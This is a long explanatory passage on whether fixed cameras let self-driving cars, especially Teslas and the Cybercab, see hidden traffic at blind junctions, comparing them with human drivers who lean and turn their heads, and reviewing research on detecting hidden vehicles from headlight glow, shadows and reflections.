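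Changing position within the lane helps most while the car is still approaching. From 10 feet behind the vans' edge, moving 3 feet to the right increases the view to the left from about 10 feet to 14, but reduces the view to the right from 17 feet to 8. Narksri built a planner that chooses the car's position in the lane for the best view, and in most simulated cases it detected hidden vehicles earlier than a baseline planner did. For the final few inches at a stop sign, though, the same 3-foot shift reduces the intrusion by only about half an inch.

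### The case for leaving the cameras where they are

Armstrong notes that each corner camera needs wiring and adds another video stream for the car's computer to process. Tesla argues more broadly in its patent that better software can replace sensors that complicate manufacturing and introduce their own faults. That argument is reasonable against a camera that would duplicate a view the car already has, but much weaker against one that would see something no existing camera can.

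Dirt is a bigger problem low on the nose, where a lens catches spray from the road. Tesla warns that its cameras perform worse when a lens is dirty or obstructed, and it fits the Model Y's bumper camera with a sprayer. Teslarati reports that customers' cars typically have no washers for the side and rear cameras, although Tesla has added them to the Model Ys in its robotaxi fleet. A video described in Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026) shows jets cleaning the Cybercab's fender, B-pillar and rear cameras. Tesla also received a patent in May 2026 for a system that detects debris on a lens from image quality, then sprays and wipes the lens. So Tesla can keep exposed cameras clean if it pays for the equipment.

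Bumpers also take knocks in car parks, and a camera turned by one degree would misplace a vehicle 386 feet away by nearly 7 feet. When a camera has shifted, Tesla tells owners to clear its calibration and let the car recalibrate it, which typically takes 20 to 25 miles of driving. A camera in the B-pillar is far better protected, and it sits high enough to see over a low wall or a bonnet that would block a camera in the bumper.

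Some members of firsttruck's forum blamed the road. One argued that traffic is going too fast for the conditions if it cannot cope with a bumper protruding two feet, and another that building rules already forbid fences and pillars that block the view at a corner. They have a point about badly designed junctions, but parked vans can also block the view temporarily, and a car has to handle whatever obstructions are there.

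The need to retrofit existing cars is probably the strongest practical objection to adding corner cameras. Armstrong reports that a mechanic can swap a fender or pillar camera in under five minutes, and Tesla has replaced fender cameras for free after some owners complained of glare. But new corner cameras would need holes, wiring and perhaps spare computing capacity in cars that Tesla designed without them. With 1.7 million people paying for FSD, even a cheap modification would be expensive in total.

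That objection is much weaker for the Cybercab. Tesla designed it from the start to operate without a driver, it is still early in production, and its cameras already have washers. It is also the car that most needs a better view from the nose, because it has no driver to lean forward and look.

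## How human drivers look around obstructions

A driver at the stop sign can lean forward to move their eyes about half a metre without moving the car, but a camera in the door pillar is fixed in place. Leaning changes what the vans hide because it moves the head to a new position, which glancing or turning the head does not do.

### Turning the eyes, turning the head and leaning

Turning the eyes doesn't change where the driver is looking from, so a car hidden behind a van stays hidden. Turning the head covers a wider angle and also moves the eyes several centimetres, because they sit in front of the neck. But when a driver turns to look left, the eyes move back and towards the left-hand van, which makes the view past it very slightly worse.

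Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The effects of age on the contributions of head and eye movements* that a driver at a T-junction has to look about 85 degrees to each side to cover the sight triangle. The eyes can turn about 55 degrees at most, and they rarely move more than 15 degrees at a time, so drivers also have to turn their heads to cover much of the angle.

Leaning forward brings the eye closer to level with the corner. The formula for the visible distance is easier to use here in the form

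*x* = *w* + *wd* ÷ *r*

where *r* is now how far the eye is short of the corner. At the roomier hedge corner, *w* (sideways to the corner) is 3 metres and *d* (from the corner to the middle of the lane) is 4 metres. From 1 metre short, the driver sees 3 + 12 ÷ 1, or 15 metres up the road. Leaning forward 0.5 metres halves *r*, and the view grows to 3 + 12 ÷ 0.5, or 27 metres. With traffic at 35 mph, the driver gets 1.7 seconds of warning instead of 1.0.

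A driver can realistically lean forward half a metre. The Cybertruck forum member's measurements imply a lean of 16 to 24 inches (0.4 to 0.6 metres), if an upright driver's eyes are 8 inches ahead of the pillar.

The same lean reveals far more road close to the corner. From 2 metres short of the corner, it extends the visible road from 9 metres to 11. From 0.6 metres short, it extends it from 23 metres to 123, which is enough to meet the US standard for a left turn at 35 mph. A driver therefore does best to roll forward before leaning. Leaning sideways helps much less. From 1 metre short, moving the head half a metre away from the hedge adds 2.5 metres, and the driver loses some of the view in the other direction.

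A car could gain the same 12 metres by rolling forward half a metre, but its bumper would move forward too. The driver's only geometric advantage over a fixed camera is being able to move their eyes forward without moving the car, and this isn't enough at the parked vans.

### Looking around a roof pillar

The most useful experiment on moving the head involved an obstruction on the car itself, the A-pillars on either side of the windscreen. These posts are only about 10 centimetres wide but close to the driver's face. A pillar 70 centimetres from the eye hides a strip about 21 metres wide at a distance of 150 metres. Wade and Hammond (2002), in *Forward Looking Blindspots*, checked their own version of this calculation in an open lot, where someone walked in arcs 30 and 60 metres from the driver's position. They suspected that having two eyes would shrink the hidden area, but the measured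 area matched the calculation.

A strip that wide can hide a car for a long time. When two cars on course to collide approach a crossroads at steady speeds, each driver sees the other in a constant direction. If the pillar lies in that direction, the other car can stay hidden behind it until the crash.

Wade and Hammond reproduced this situation in a simulator at the University of Minnesota. Twenty-eight volunteers, aged 21 to 60 (average 29), sat in a real car surrounded by screens and drove along a bare rural road at about 55 mph. At each of eight junctions, another vehicle approached from the left or right. In half the trials, the computer adjusted that vehicle's speed to keep it behind the pillar until the driver was 30 metres from the junction, about 1.2 seconds away at 55 mph. In the other half, the vehicle drove at a fixed speed. Half the junctions had yield signs, which made no measurable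 difference.

The researchers watched the drivers directly and on video, and sorted the 224 crossings by how actively the driver had scanned.

| How the driver scanned | Crossings | Detected the other vehicle | Collided with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes fixed ahead | 14 | 7.1% | 57.1% |
| Moved the eyes only | 98 | 45.9% | 56.1% |
| Turned the head as well | 76 | 78.9% | 34.2% |
| Moved the head around the pillar | 36 | 86.1% | 11.1% |

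Drivers who moved only their eyes detected far more vehicles than those who stared ahead, but collided just as often. Drivers who moved their heads around the pillar had a collision rate two-thirds lower than those who turned their heads, although they detected only slightly more vehicles. That difference in detection wasn't statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that looking around the pillar reveals the other vehicle sooner. Drivers who only turned their heads failed to detect 16 vehicles but hit 26, so in at least 10 of those collisions the driver had detected the other vehicle, presumably too late. According to Wade and Hammond, anyone sitting elsewhere in the car could easily have seen these vehicles for perhaps 10 seconds before the collision.

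The result matches the geometric prediction, but the experiment doesn't prove that moving the head caused the whole improvement. The drivers chose how to scan, and those who moved their heads may have been more careful in other ways. The last row is also based on only 36 crossings and four collisions, and the statistical tests treated all 224 crossings as independent even though each driver made eight of them.

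A pillar is much easier to look around than a van because it is so close to the driver that moving the head sideways by roughly the pillar's width uncovers nearly everything behind it. To see past a van, the driver's eye has to be almost level with the corner. So the experiment is good evidence that changing the viewpoint can help, but its collision rates don't apply to the stop sign.

Tesla's cameras avoid the pillar problem altogether, because none of them has a roof pillar in front of it.

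Matsui and Oikawa (2024), in *Effect of A-Pillar Blind Spots on a Driver's Pedestrian Visibility*, measured how much the A-pillar hid a pedestrian from the driver of a real saloon and truck. A professional test driver turned left and right at an intersection, watching a model pedestrian from the moment it came into view. The worst case was a right turn in the saloon with the pedestrian on the far side, when the pillar hid the pedestrian for 46.1 percent of the car's path. In the truck, it hid the pedestrian for 17.8 percent of the path on the same turn. The driver evidently sat on the right, so the equivalent in the United States would be a left turn.

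*The illusion of absence*, a paper on this kind of accident, explains that the pillar on the driver's side hides more because it is closer to the eye and covers a wider angle. Its blind spot can also pass over the pedestrian crossing twice, moving forward before the turn and backward during it. Matsui and Oikawa's figures come from one driver in two vehicles, so they can't show how often people miss a pedestrian this way. But this driver lost sight of the pedestrian for almost half the path despite knowing where to look.

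The pillars matter mostly once a car leaving the side street starts to turn. While the car waits at the stop line, cross traffic approaches from almost directly to the side, so the driver looks for it through the door windows.

### How widely drivers look before a junction

Savage and colleagues at Harvard Medical School measured how far drivers turn their heads and eyes, rather than how far they lean. They recruited 51 people, but simulator sickness, tracking faults and noisy data reduced the sample to 11 older drivers (average age 67) and 18 younger ones (average age 27). Each person drove twice through a simulated city while six cameras tracked their head and eyes.

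The analysis covered 7,486 sideways scans in the last 100 metres before 15 four-way junctions. Buildings blocked the view on one or both sides at 11 of the junctions. A scan counted as "head and eye" if the head turned by at least a threshold angle, which rose from 4 to 10 degrees as the driver approached the junction, and as "eye only" otherwise.

*Head Scanning Behavior Predicts Hazard Detection Safety Before Entering an Intersection* gives the results for 16 other junctions on each drive, where a motorcycle appeared as a hazard.

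| | Older drivers | Younger drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of head-and-eye scans | 46.6° | 53° |
| Average size of eye-only scans | 9.2° | 10.1° |
| Head-and-eye scans per junction | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Eye-only scans per junction | 7 | 6 |
| Motorcycles missed | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| Response time when detected | 2.6 s | 2.3 s |
| Safe responses | 83% | 82% |

Older drivers scanned about as often as younger ones, but made fewer large scans and more small ones. A stiff neck can't fully explain this, because the eyes' contribution to the large scans shrank by more than the head's. Older drivers also missed twice as many motorcycles, but they drove more slowly and responded safely just as often as younger drivers.

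Both groups' average scans were well below the 85 degrees that a driver needs at a T-junction. But the averages include scans made up to 100 metres away, where the cross street covers a smaller angle, and drivers made larger scans as they got closer. The averages therefore don't show that drivers waiting at a stop line fail to look far enough.

When drivers missed a motorcycle, it was usually because they had not made a scan with a substantial head movement. Drivers made larger scans before safe responses than before unsafe ones (28.8 degrees on average, against 20.6), and more of them (9.4 against 6.6). Scans with a head movement predicted a safe response better than eye-only scans, which did little to help drivers detect hazards off to the side. *Changes in Drivers' Visual Performance during the Collision Avoidance Process* likewise reports a lower collision rate among drivers who scanned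 more often at junctions.

In the Harvard experiments, "head movement" means turning the head, not leaning. The experiments are therefore evidence for looking widely, which a car with cameras on every side does without moving anything, but not for the separate claim that a driver benefits from being able to move their viewpoint. The evidence for that claim is the geometry and the last row of Wade and Hammond's table.

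### One direction at a time

A driver cannot look left and right at once. *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System* cites research in which drivers took 1.8 to 2.9 seconds to identify approaching vehicles before leaving the stop line. A vehicle at 35 mph covers roughly 90 to 150 feet in that time. A driver who looks left, then right, then goes is relying on an outdated view of the left, where a vehicle that a hedge hid during the first look may now be visible. Only a few drivers look again after they start to move, while they still have a chance to stop.

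Drivers make up for some of this by glancing repeatedly. In *Driving With Hemianopia X*, a simulator study, drivers with normal vision averaged 4.6 scans to each side as they approached a junction. In *Comparing the responses and visual behaviors of older and younger drivers* (Zhao, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), 24 drivers in a simulator looked more towards the side with the poorer view. They scanned less in the last 20 metres before the junction, probably because they were busy steering through it.

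Zhao and colleagues found that older drivers took longer than younger ones to brake when a cyclist appeared two seconds before a collision, because they were slower to perceive the cyclist, not slower to move their foot. When the cyclist appeared only one second before, the two age groups reacted about equally fast. Habit seems to explain part of the age difference in scanning. *Age-Related Differences in Vehicle Control and Eye Movement Patterns at Intersections* (Yamani, Horrey and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which training doubled how often older drivers glanced towards possible threats.

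Drivers also stop paying attention. In 44 percent of crossings, people moved only their eyes, which Wade and Hammond attributed to complacency on the empty road. Most drivers scanned more actively after their first collision, though sometimes only briefly. Several never changed their scanning enough, even after repeated collisions.

A second task while driving may disrupt scanning less than one would expect. Savage and colleagues had people follow another car on one of their two drives, and the number of scans fell only slightly near the junction. The drivers didn't have to follow closely, though, and a phone would presumably take far more of their attention.

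Cameras don't have these lapses. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* lists consistency, freedom from fatigue and 360-degree coverage among their advantages over human eyes. A car with cameras on all sides records left and right at the same time, and does so equally well after ten hours of driving. But software still has to recognise what the cameras record, so full coverage doesn't guarantee that the software will miss fewer motorcycles than the Harvard drivers did.

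At an open junction, the cameras' constant coverage is probably more useful than a human driver's ability to lean. At a blind junction, constant coverage lets the software react as soon as a vehicle comes into view, but it doesn't let the cameras see the vehicle any sooner.

### The argument that people drive with their eyes alone

Tesla has argued for years that cameras must be enough for a self-driving car because people drive by eye. Miller recounts that at the company's Autonomy Day in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, reminded the audience that they had driven there using vision and were "not shooting lasers" out of their eyes. In an October 2021 remark reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2021), Musk said that "humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets", and concluded that cameras and silicon neural nets were the only way to a general solution. He has since made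 a stronger claim, with AI Magazine (2025) quoting him as saying that if people manage with two eyes, a car with eight cameras should do "dramatically better".

If eyes and a brain are enough to drive a car, driving doesn't strictly require a sensor that measures distance. Waymo's Dolgov accepts this, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He called human driving a "proof of existence" and said cameras alone were a reasonable choice for a company that wanted to roughly match human performance or build a driver-assistance product.

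Human drivers have shown that eyes are enough when the head can turn and lean, but this doesn't prove that cameras are enough wherever a manufacturer fixes them. A Tesla at the stop sign is more like a driver strapped upright with their head against the door pillar, with extra eyes for the other directions. That person could probably drive well on most roads, but at a hedge or a van they would have to pull out farther than a driver who can lean. We can't judge how well that would go from the safety record of ordinary drivers.

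CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Says Teslas Can Be "Superhuman"* (2020) discussed Musk's description of human eyes as "2 cameras" and pointed out that they come with a head and neck. Having eight cameras instead of two makes up for the neck's ability to turn, because each camera can watch a different direction, but it makes up for leaning only if one camera is farther forward and faces sideways.

A Tesla can also change its view by rolling forward, although this moves its bumper forward too. People can lean without moving the car, but many never do, and Wade and Hammond's drivers moved their heads around the pillar in only about one crossing in six. Drivers may lean more at a corner where a van is obviously in the way, but none of these experiments measured that.

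The comparison with human eyes leaves out other differences. Miller notes that drivers hear sirens and feel a loss of grip, and that their eyes have separate receptors for dim light and for colour, which helps them see better than cameras in the dark. Musk's October 2026 admission, reported in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026), is consistent with the point about night vision. Matching human drivers may also be too low a target, since about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year.

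Dolgov's objection that camera-only safety levels off too early is about that target. His examples include a dust storm in Phoenix that blinded the camera while lidar detected a pedestrian, children chasing dogs across an unlit street, and a leaf stuck to a sensor. In each case, the camera gets a poor image even though nothing on the road blocks its view.

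## Headlight glow, shadows and reflections as signs of hidden traffic

At night, the headlights of a car behind the parked vans light up the road ahead of it, the buildings opposite and any trees nearby. Some of that light scatters towards the waiting car before anyone in it can see the other vehicle. Drivers use such cues all the time. A camera can record them without being at the nose of the car, because the lit surfaces are often straight ahead. Tesla's windscreen cameras, for example, have a good view of a wall on the far side of the main road.

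Lidar can't detect headlight glow, because it measures the same distance to a wall whether or not a headlight is shining on it. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (Ohnemus, Ewecker and colleagues, 2020) points out that a patch of glow isn't a physical object, so cameras may be the only suitable sensors for it.

### What drivers can notice before a vehicle appears

Headlight glow can reveal a hidden car because walls, leaves and dry tarmac scatter light in all directions. The light reaching a surface falls with the square of the distance from the headlight. If a headlight sends 10,000 candela towards a wall, the wall receives 1 lux from 100 metres away and 4 lux from 50 metres. On an unlit road, 1 lux is several times the light of a full moon. Under street lighting of 10 lux, that 1 lux adds only 10 percent, and on an overcast day of 10,000 lux, even 4 lux adds 0.04 percent. A car with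 its lights off produces no glow.

Rain leaves a film of water on the road that acts partly as a mirror, sending much of a headlight's beam onward down the main road instead of scattering it sideways to the waiting car. The film also stretches the reflections of street lamps and shop signs into long bright streaks that software can confuse with headlights.

A vehicle's shadow can arrive before the vehicle does, but usually only just before. If the sun is directly behind a car 5 feet tall and 20 degrees above the horizon, the shadow reaches about 14 feet ahead, which gives 0.3 seconds of warning at 35 mph. A hidden vehicle also blocks some light from the sky or lamps, which darkens the ground near a corner, usually too slightly for a person to notice.

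Shop windows can give much more warning, and they work in daylight. Suppose a flat window is parallel to the main road, 40 feet beyond the vans' edge. Light from a car in the near lane reflects off the glass and back through the gap between the vans. The earlier formula for the visible distance, *x* = *w*(*d* + *r*) ÷ *r*, still applies if *d* is the length of the path from the corner to the glass and back to the lane, which is 40 + 34, or 74 feet. From 10 feet behind the vans' edge, the reflection shows a car 50 feet up the road, while the direct view ends at 10 feet. From 2 feet behind, they reach 228 and 24 feet respectively.

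The glass has to be in the right place, though. For the 228-foot view, the light bounces off a point 126 feet up the street, where there may be brick or a parked lorry instead of glass. A single pane reflects only about 8 percent of the light that hits it squarely, and perhaps 30 percent at this shallow angle, so a brightly lit shop can hide the reflection. Software also has to recognise that the car is a reflection, because its image appears to be inside the shop. Parked cars also reflect traffic in their doors and windows, but the curved panels shrink and distort the image.

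Some blind junctions have a roadside mirror that shows hidden traffic. The mirror bulges outward to cover a wide angle, which makes everything in it look small. In a mirror with a 3-metre radius of curvature, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away forms an image only 5 centimetres wide. A camera 10 metres from the mirror that records 20 pixels per degree would capture that image about 5 pixels across, or about 3 pixels if the car were 100 metres from the mirror. That may be enough to detect a vehicle, especially at night when its headlights show as bright dots, but not to judge its speed well. Frost or dirt on the mirror, or a knock that turns it, can hide the vehicle completely.

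Drivers also look through the windows of parked cars. This direct view depends on the height of the eye or camera and on the tint of the glass. Two panes that each let through 70 percent of the light together pass about half of it, while two panes of dark privacy glass at 20 percent together pass only 4 percent. The vans at the stop sign have solid sides, so neither a driver nor a camera can see through them.

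### How much earlier people notice headlights

Emilio Oldenziel, Lars Ohnemus and Sascha Saralajew, in research at the carmaker Porsche published in 2020, measured the value of headlight glow by comparing drivers on roads at night with a camera system already in production. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same team, reports that drivers recognised an oncoming vehicle an average of 1.7 seconds earlier than the camera system. A car at 35 mph covers 87 feet in that time.

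The recordings that the team later published mark four moments in each encounter: when the oncoming vehicle's light first appeared in the image, when the driver recognised the vehicle, when it came into direct view, and when the production system detected it. Drivers took about 0.8 seconds to react to the first light. In a comparison where drivers could respond only after the vehicle came into direct view, the camera system was about 0.2 seconds faster, so the drivers' advantage came from using the glow.

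Part of the 1.7 seconds passed after the vehicle had come into view. The production system looked for headlights as sharp points of light, so it needed an almost complete view of the vehicle, and then it checked several frames before reporting anything. Ewecker and colleagues cite measurements of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds between capturing an image and adjusting the headlights in systems of this kind. Faster software could close part of the gap without using glow.

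The study also used oncoming vehicles on rural roads, hidden by a bend or a line of trees, with their headlights pointing roughly towards the test car. At the stop sign, the beams cross in front of the waiting car. They still light the road and buildings ahead, but the study's figure of 1.7 seconds may not apply exactly there.

### Teaching a detector to find the glow

Glow is hard to label for training because it has no clear edge. Detection software normally learns from pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object, but a patch of light on a guardrail fades out gradually. Ohnemus and colleagues instead marked the brightest part of each patch with a single point. Their dataset, PVDN, contains 59,746 greyscale images from 346 rural night scenes. About 43 percent of the 157,835 labelled points mark indirect light, such as reflections and glare, and the rest mark headlights in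 direct view.

*A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) added a first set of detectors trained on these images, and Ewecker and colleagues improved one of them. Their detector first compares each pixel with the average of a small window around it. In dark parts of the image, a pixel passes if it is about 40 percent brighter than that average. The detector groups neighbouring bright pixels into boxes, and a small neural network decides whether each box contains light from an oncoming vehicle. A tracker then follows the boxes and reports a vehicle only after detecting it in at least five frames.

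Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that contain light from a vehicle, and recall is the share of the labelled lights that the detector finds.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original PVDN detector | 90% | 64% |
| Ewecker and colleagues | 85% | 80% |
| YOLOv5x, a large general-purpose detector | 99% | 76% |

The improved detector finds more of the light but makes more false detections, and roughly one in seven of its boxes is wrong. These scores cover headlights in direct view as well as glow, so they probably overstate how well it detects glow alone. But each vehicle in the images has about three labelled lights on average, so the detector can miss one and still detect the vehicle.

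On 39 recorded sequences, the system with the tracker detected vehicles an average of 1.6 seconds earlier than the production camera, about as early as human drivers did. Without the tracker, the lead was 2.1 seconds. The tracker delays detection by half a second because it filters out brief false detections. The production camera detected no vehicle in 18 of the sequences, so its average covers only the other 21.

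In one scene, light appeared on a guardrail between trees, and the new detector picked it up half a second later. Because the trees kept interrupting the view, the tracker only confirmed a vehicle at 2.6 seconds, while it was still hidden. The production camera detected it at 3.8 seconds. The car used the 1.2-second lead to dim part of its high beam before the other driver came into view.

A wrong detection does little harm when the information is used only to dim headlights, because it just darkens a patch of road for a moment. The team also had the headlights respond only to the brightest detected light, so the system didn't have to work out which lights belonged to which vehicle or where a hidden vehicle would emerge. A car at a junction has to determine both, because it should respond differently to glow from the left than to glow from a car turning around in a driveway opposite.

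The software also estimated distance poorly. It assumed the light lay on a flat road and calculated where the camera's line of sight met that surface. For indirect light, its median estimate was 32 percent too short. Even a perfect estimate would give the distance to the lit guardrail, not to the car behind the bend. Ewecker and colleagues concluded that their system might still be too imprecise for planning a path or for emergency braking, and they left city junctions to future work.

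In an interview for Eraneos' *Provident Detection of Vehicles at Night*, published in January 2021, Oldenziel called the original study a proof of concept and predicted that the next generation of driver-assistance cameras would include the feature. Later test drives took the feature onto public roads, but the test car carried a server-class graphics processor that no production car of the time had.

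### City streets and new cameras

A detector that works on one set of roads may fail on another. In *Night-time Vehicle Detection Based on Observable Light Cues Using Deep Learning*, Ivarsson and Zacke (2023) trained six neural networks to classify whole images, without boxes or points, by whether they showed signs of an oncoming car. The best reached 88 percent accuracy on PVDN's test images. On a separate dataset, networks trained on PVDN reached 71 percent at best. Both test sets had equal numbers of images with and without a car, so guessing would score 50 percent. The networks therefore lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing on the new data.

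City streets are also harder than country roads because they contain so many other lights. *PVDN Urban Dataset* (Ewecker, 2023) contains over 14,000 images from 140 night scenes in two medium-sized German cities, with each reflection from an oncoming vehicle outlined pixel by pixel. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night in Urban Scenarios* (Ewecker, 2025), a doctoral thesis, found that people anticipate hidden vehicles in cities, mostly from light reflections, but slightly less than in the countryside. The thesis also tested large pretrained networks on the new images, with promising results but too many false detections.

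This is the most relevant evidence for a car waiting at a stop sign, and it is mixed. The cue exists in cities and people use it, so a camera that records the same light could use it too. But software that often mistakes a shop sign or a street lamp for an approaching car would keep the car at the line unnecessarily.

A driving network trained end to end, meaning directly from camera images to steering and speed, could avoid the labelling problem. If the human drivers in its training videos slow down when a wall lights up, the network could learn to do the same without anyone marking the glow. It could equally learn to ignore faint light, because in most of its training the vehicle soon comes into full view, which is a much stronger signal for predicting the driver's braking. Ohnemus and colleagues thought a purely end-to-end approach usually unsuitable for driver assistance because engineers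 couldn't understand why the system behaved as it did. If a car slows near a bright wall, for example, engineers might not be able to tell whether it is responding to the glow or only to the narrow street.

### Detecting movement from light on the ground

The first research on faint shadows tracked people walking behind walls. *Turning Corners into Cameras* (Bouman, Ye and colleagues, 2017) showed that ordinary video of the ground beside a corner contains enough information to do this.

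A point on the ground right against the line of the wall receives no light from the hidden area. Moving around the corner, each point receives light from a slightly larger slice of that area. If θ is the angle around the corner, the brightness of the ground is

*B*(θ) = *a* × (*V* + ∫ *h*(φ) dφ), with the integral running from 0 to θ

Here *a* is how reflective the ground is, *V* is the light from the visible side, and *h*(φ) is the light from the hidden side in direction φ. Differentiating with respect to θ gives *a* × *h*(θ), the hidden light arriving from direction θ, scaled by the ground's reflectivity. Software that measures how brightness varies with angle around the corner can therefore work out which direction changes in the hidden light come from.

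Bouman and colleagues subtracted the average frame of each video to remove the fixed pattern of the floor, then calculated this change for each frame. This produced a strip one pixel high that showed the direction of each moving person over time. The method worked indoors and outdoors, on a sunny day, on wet ground and as rain began to fall, although raindrops added false marks. The signal was less than 0.1 percent of the brightness in the original video.

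Bouman and colleagues could recover a hidden person's direction from one corner, but not their distance, so they combined the two edges of an open doorway to locate the person in two dimensions. *Two-Dimensional Non-Line-of-Sight Scene Estimation from a Single Edge Occluder* (Seidel, Murray-Bruce and colleagues, 2020) estimates distance from a single edge as well, using the way light fades farther from the corner. A parked van works less well as an edge than a wall does, because light also comes through underneath.

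A car's camera moves, which adds a difficulty. A team at MIT, with Toyota funding, built a system called ShadowCam to deal with this. *ShadowCam* (Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first version, which relied on printed markers on the ground. *Infrastructure-free NLoS Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Cars* (Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for them. The newer version processes ten frames at a time, about half a second of video, in four steps.

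1. It aligns the frames. Software estimates how the camera has moved and warps each frame to match the viewpoint of the first. For flat ground the warp is *R* − *t n*ᵀ ÷ *d*, where *R* is the camera's rotation, *t* its movement, *n* the direction perpendicular to the ground and *d* the camera's distance from it.
2. It crops the frames to the patch of ground where a shadow should appear. The researchers marked this patch by hand for each corner.
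3. It averages the frames and amplifies the faint differences between them.
4. It counts the pixels that have changed by more than a threshold, and classifies the sequence as "dynamic" if the total is high enough and "static" if not.

The vehicle then drives at whichever is lower, its planned speed or the speed that ShadowCam allows.

Naser and colleagues first tested the system at seven indoor corners, with people moving unseen on the other side. It classified about 70 percent of sequences correctly with or without markers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better on static scenes than on moving ones because the team had set it to stop only for fairly strong movement, to keep the ride smooth.

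The researchers then put ShadowCam in a car in a dark parking garage, with another car approaching from the right with its headlights on. In one run, ShadowCam detected the approaching car 0.72 seconds before the test car's lidar did. Over three further runs with human drivers, its accuracy averaged 86 percent. However, the team had tuned the threshold to that garage's lighting, and only 31 of the 125 sequences included a moving car.

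The lidar comparison shows that a camera can detect a vehicle before there is a line of sight to it, which no improvement to the lidar would have made possible from the same position. It doesn't show how much earlier than lidar a camera would typically detect a vehicle. The vehicles moved at about 3 to 5 mph, and the test car drove with its headlights off, which is illegal on public roads at night, because the software could have mistaken their moving light for another vehicle.

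The task is easier in one respect for a car stopped at a stop sign, because the frames already line up and the car's own headlights light the scene evenly. Once the car starts creeping at 1 mph, it moves nearly an inch between frames at 20 frames per second, and the frames no longer line up.

### What the camera has to record

Software can use a faint cue only if the image preserves it. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so one step is about 0.4 percent of the full range, and a change of 0.1 percent is too small to register reliably in any single pixel. Software can still detect that change by averaging many pixels, provided their random noise differs from one to the next.

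Bouman and colleagues filmed one scene with a phone, a consumer camera and an uncompressed industrial camera. The noise in each pixel ranged from 0.8 brightness levels for the best camera to 5.2 for the phone. Detecting a change of 0.1 levels requires averaging enough pixels to cut the noise by a factor of 8 for the best camera and 52 for the phone. Noise falls with the square root of the number of pixels averaged, so that takes 64 and about 2,700 pixels respectively. Compressed video needs even more, because compression produces errors that neighbouring pixels share, and averaging doesn't remove them.

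A long exposure collects more of the faint light on a wall, but it also overexposes the parts of the image containing street lamps and headlights. PVDN includes both long and short exposures, and Ewecker and colleagues used the short ones because the glow stood out more against the background. A camera with a wide dynamic range, which can record very bright and very dark areas at once, reduces the need to choose between long and short exposures.

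Clipping is worse than noise because it can't be undone. If a street lamp has already pushed part of a wall to the highest value the camera can record, extra light from a headlight doesn't change that value. Automatic exposure can also hide a cue, because the camera may darken the whole picture when the scene gets brighter, cancelling some of the change the software needs to detect. Raw sensor values, recorded before brightness correction and compression, avoid compression errors and hidden brightness adjustments as long as the software also has the exposure of each frame, but they don't help where the sensor itself has clipped.

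Human drivers have the advantage of recognizing what causes a change in light. A driver who sees a wall brighten on a quiet street thinks of a car, and one who sees it flicker blue thinks of a television. Bouman's experiments show that cameras can in principle detect much fainter changes, but so far the software has been better at detecting them than at identifying their causes.

### Why the absence of a cue proves little

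If the software at the stop sign finds no glow, shadow or reflection, there may still be a car coming. The software may miss a car in daylight, a car with its lights off, or one whose glow is swamped by a street lamp or has no suitable surface to fall on. A cyclist may have only a weak lamp, and an electric scooter may have none.

ShadowCam's accuracy gives a rough idea of how far a negative result can be trusted. If a moving vehicle is behind a blind corner in 10 of 100 half-second sequences, and the system is right 70 percent of the time whether or not a vehicle is there, it flags 7 of the 10 vehicles and raises 27 false alarms in the other 90 sequences. The chance of a vehicle rises from 10 percent to 21 percent when the system reports movement, but falls only to 4.5 percent, or about one in 22, when it reports none. That is still far too high for pulling out.

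Watching for longer doesn't necessarily bring that figure down. If the system misses a car because its headlights are off, it will probably miss it in the next ten sequences for the same reason, so ten negative results are hardly better evidence than one. In bright daylight, a detector that looks only for headlight glow will find nothing whether or not a car is coming, so a negative result provides no information.

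Glow on the opposite wall is therefore a good reason for the car to stay where it is or creep more slowly, but the car shouldn't go just because the wall is dark. The same caution applies to radar echoes and engine noise from around a corner.

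## Measuring an approaching car with cameras, lidar and radar

Suppose the car at the stop sign has moved up far enough to see an approaching car 386 feet (118 metres) away, the sight distance the US standard requires for a left turn. The software still has to work out the approaching car's distance and speed. At this range, the approaching car is small in the image and almost head-on.

### How large the car is in the image

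A saloon 1.5 metres tall, seen from 118 metres away, spans a vertical angle of 1.5 ÷ 118 = 0.0127 radians, or 0.73 degrees. This is about one and a half times the width of the full moon.

The number of pixels an approaching car covers depends on the camera. Electrek reports that Tesla's older Hardware 3 cars have 1.2-megapixel cameras and its Hardware 4 cars have 5-megapixel ones. Their images are about 1,280 and 2,900 pixels wide, respectively. Tesla used to list the pillar cameras' field of view as 90 degrees, which gives an average of 14 pixels per degree for the older cameras and 32 for the newer ones. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details a sixtieth of a degree apart, equivalent to about 60 pixels per degree, but only in the small area they are looking at directly.

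The newer cameras may have a wider view, which would leave fewer pixels for each degree. InsideEVs' *Tesla's New Hardware 4 May Help Make Unprotected Turns Safer* describes side-by-side images from an owner, Ryan Zohoury, that show a wider view on a Hardware 4 car. If the newer pillar cameras cover 120 degrees, they have 24 pixels per degree rather than 32.

Software that knows a car's height can calculate its distance by dividing that height by the angle it spans in the camera's view. The table shows the effect of measuring the car's height in the image one pixel too large or too small. The true distance is 118 metres and the time gap at 35 mph is 7.5 seconds.

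| | Pixels per degree | Car's height in the image | Estimated distance | Estimated time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Tesla side camera | 14 | 10 pixels | 108–131 m | 6.9–8.3 s |
| Newer Tesla side camera | 32 | 23 pixels | 113–123 m | 7.2–7.9 s |
| Human eye (equivalent) | 60 | 44 pixels | 115–121 m | 7.4–7.7 s |

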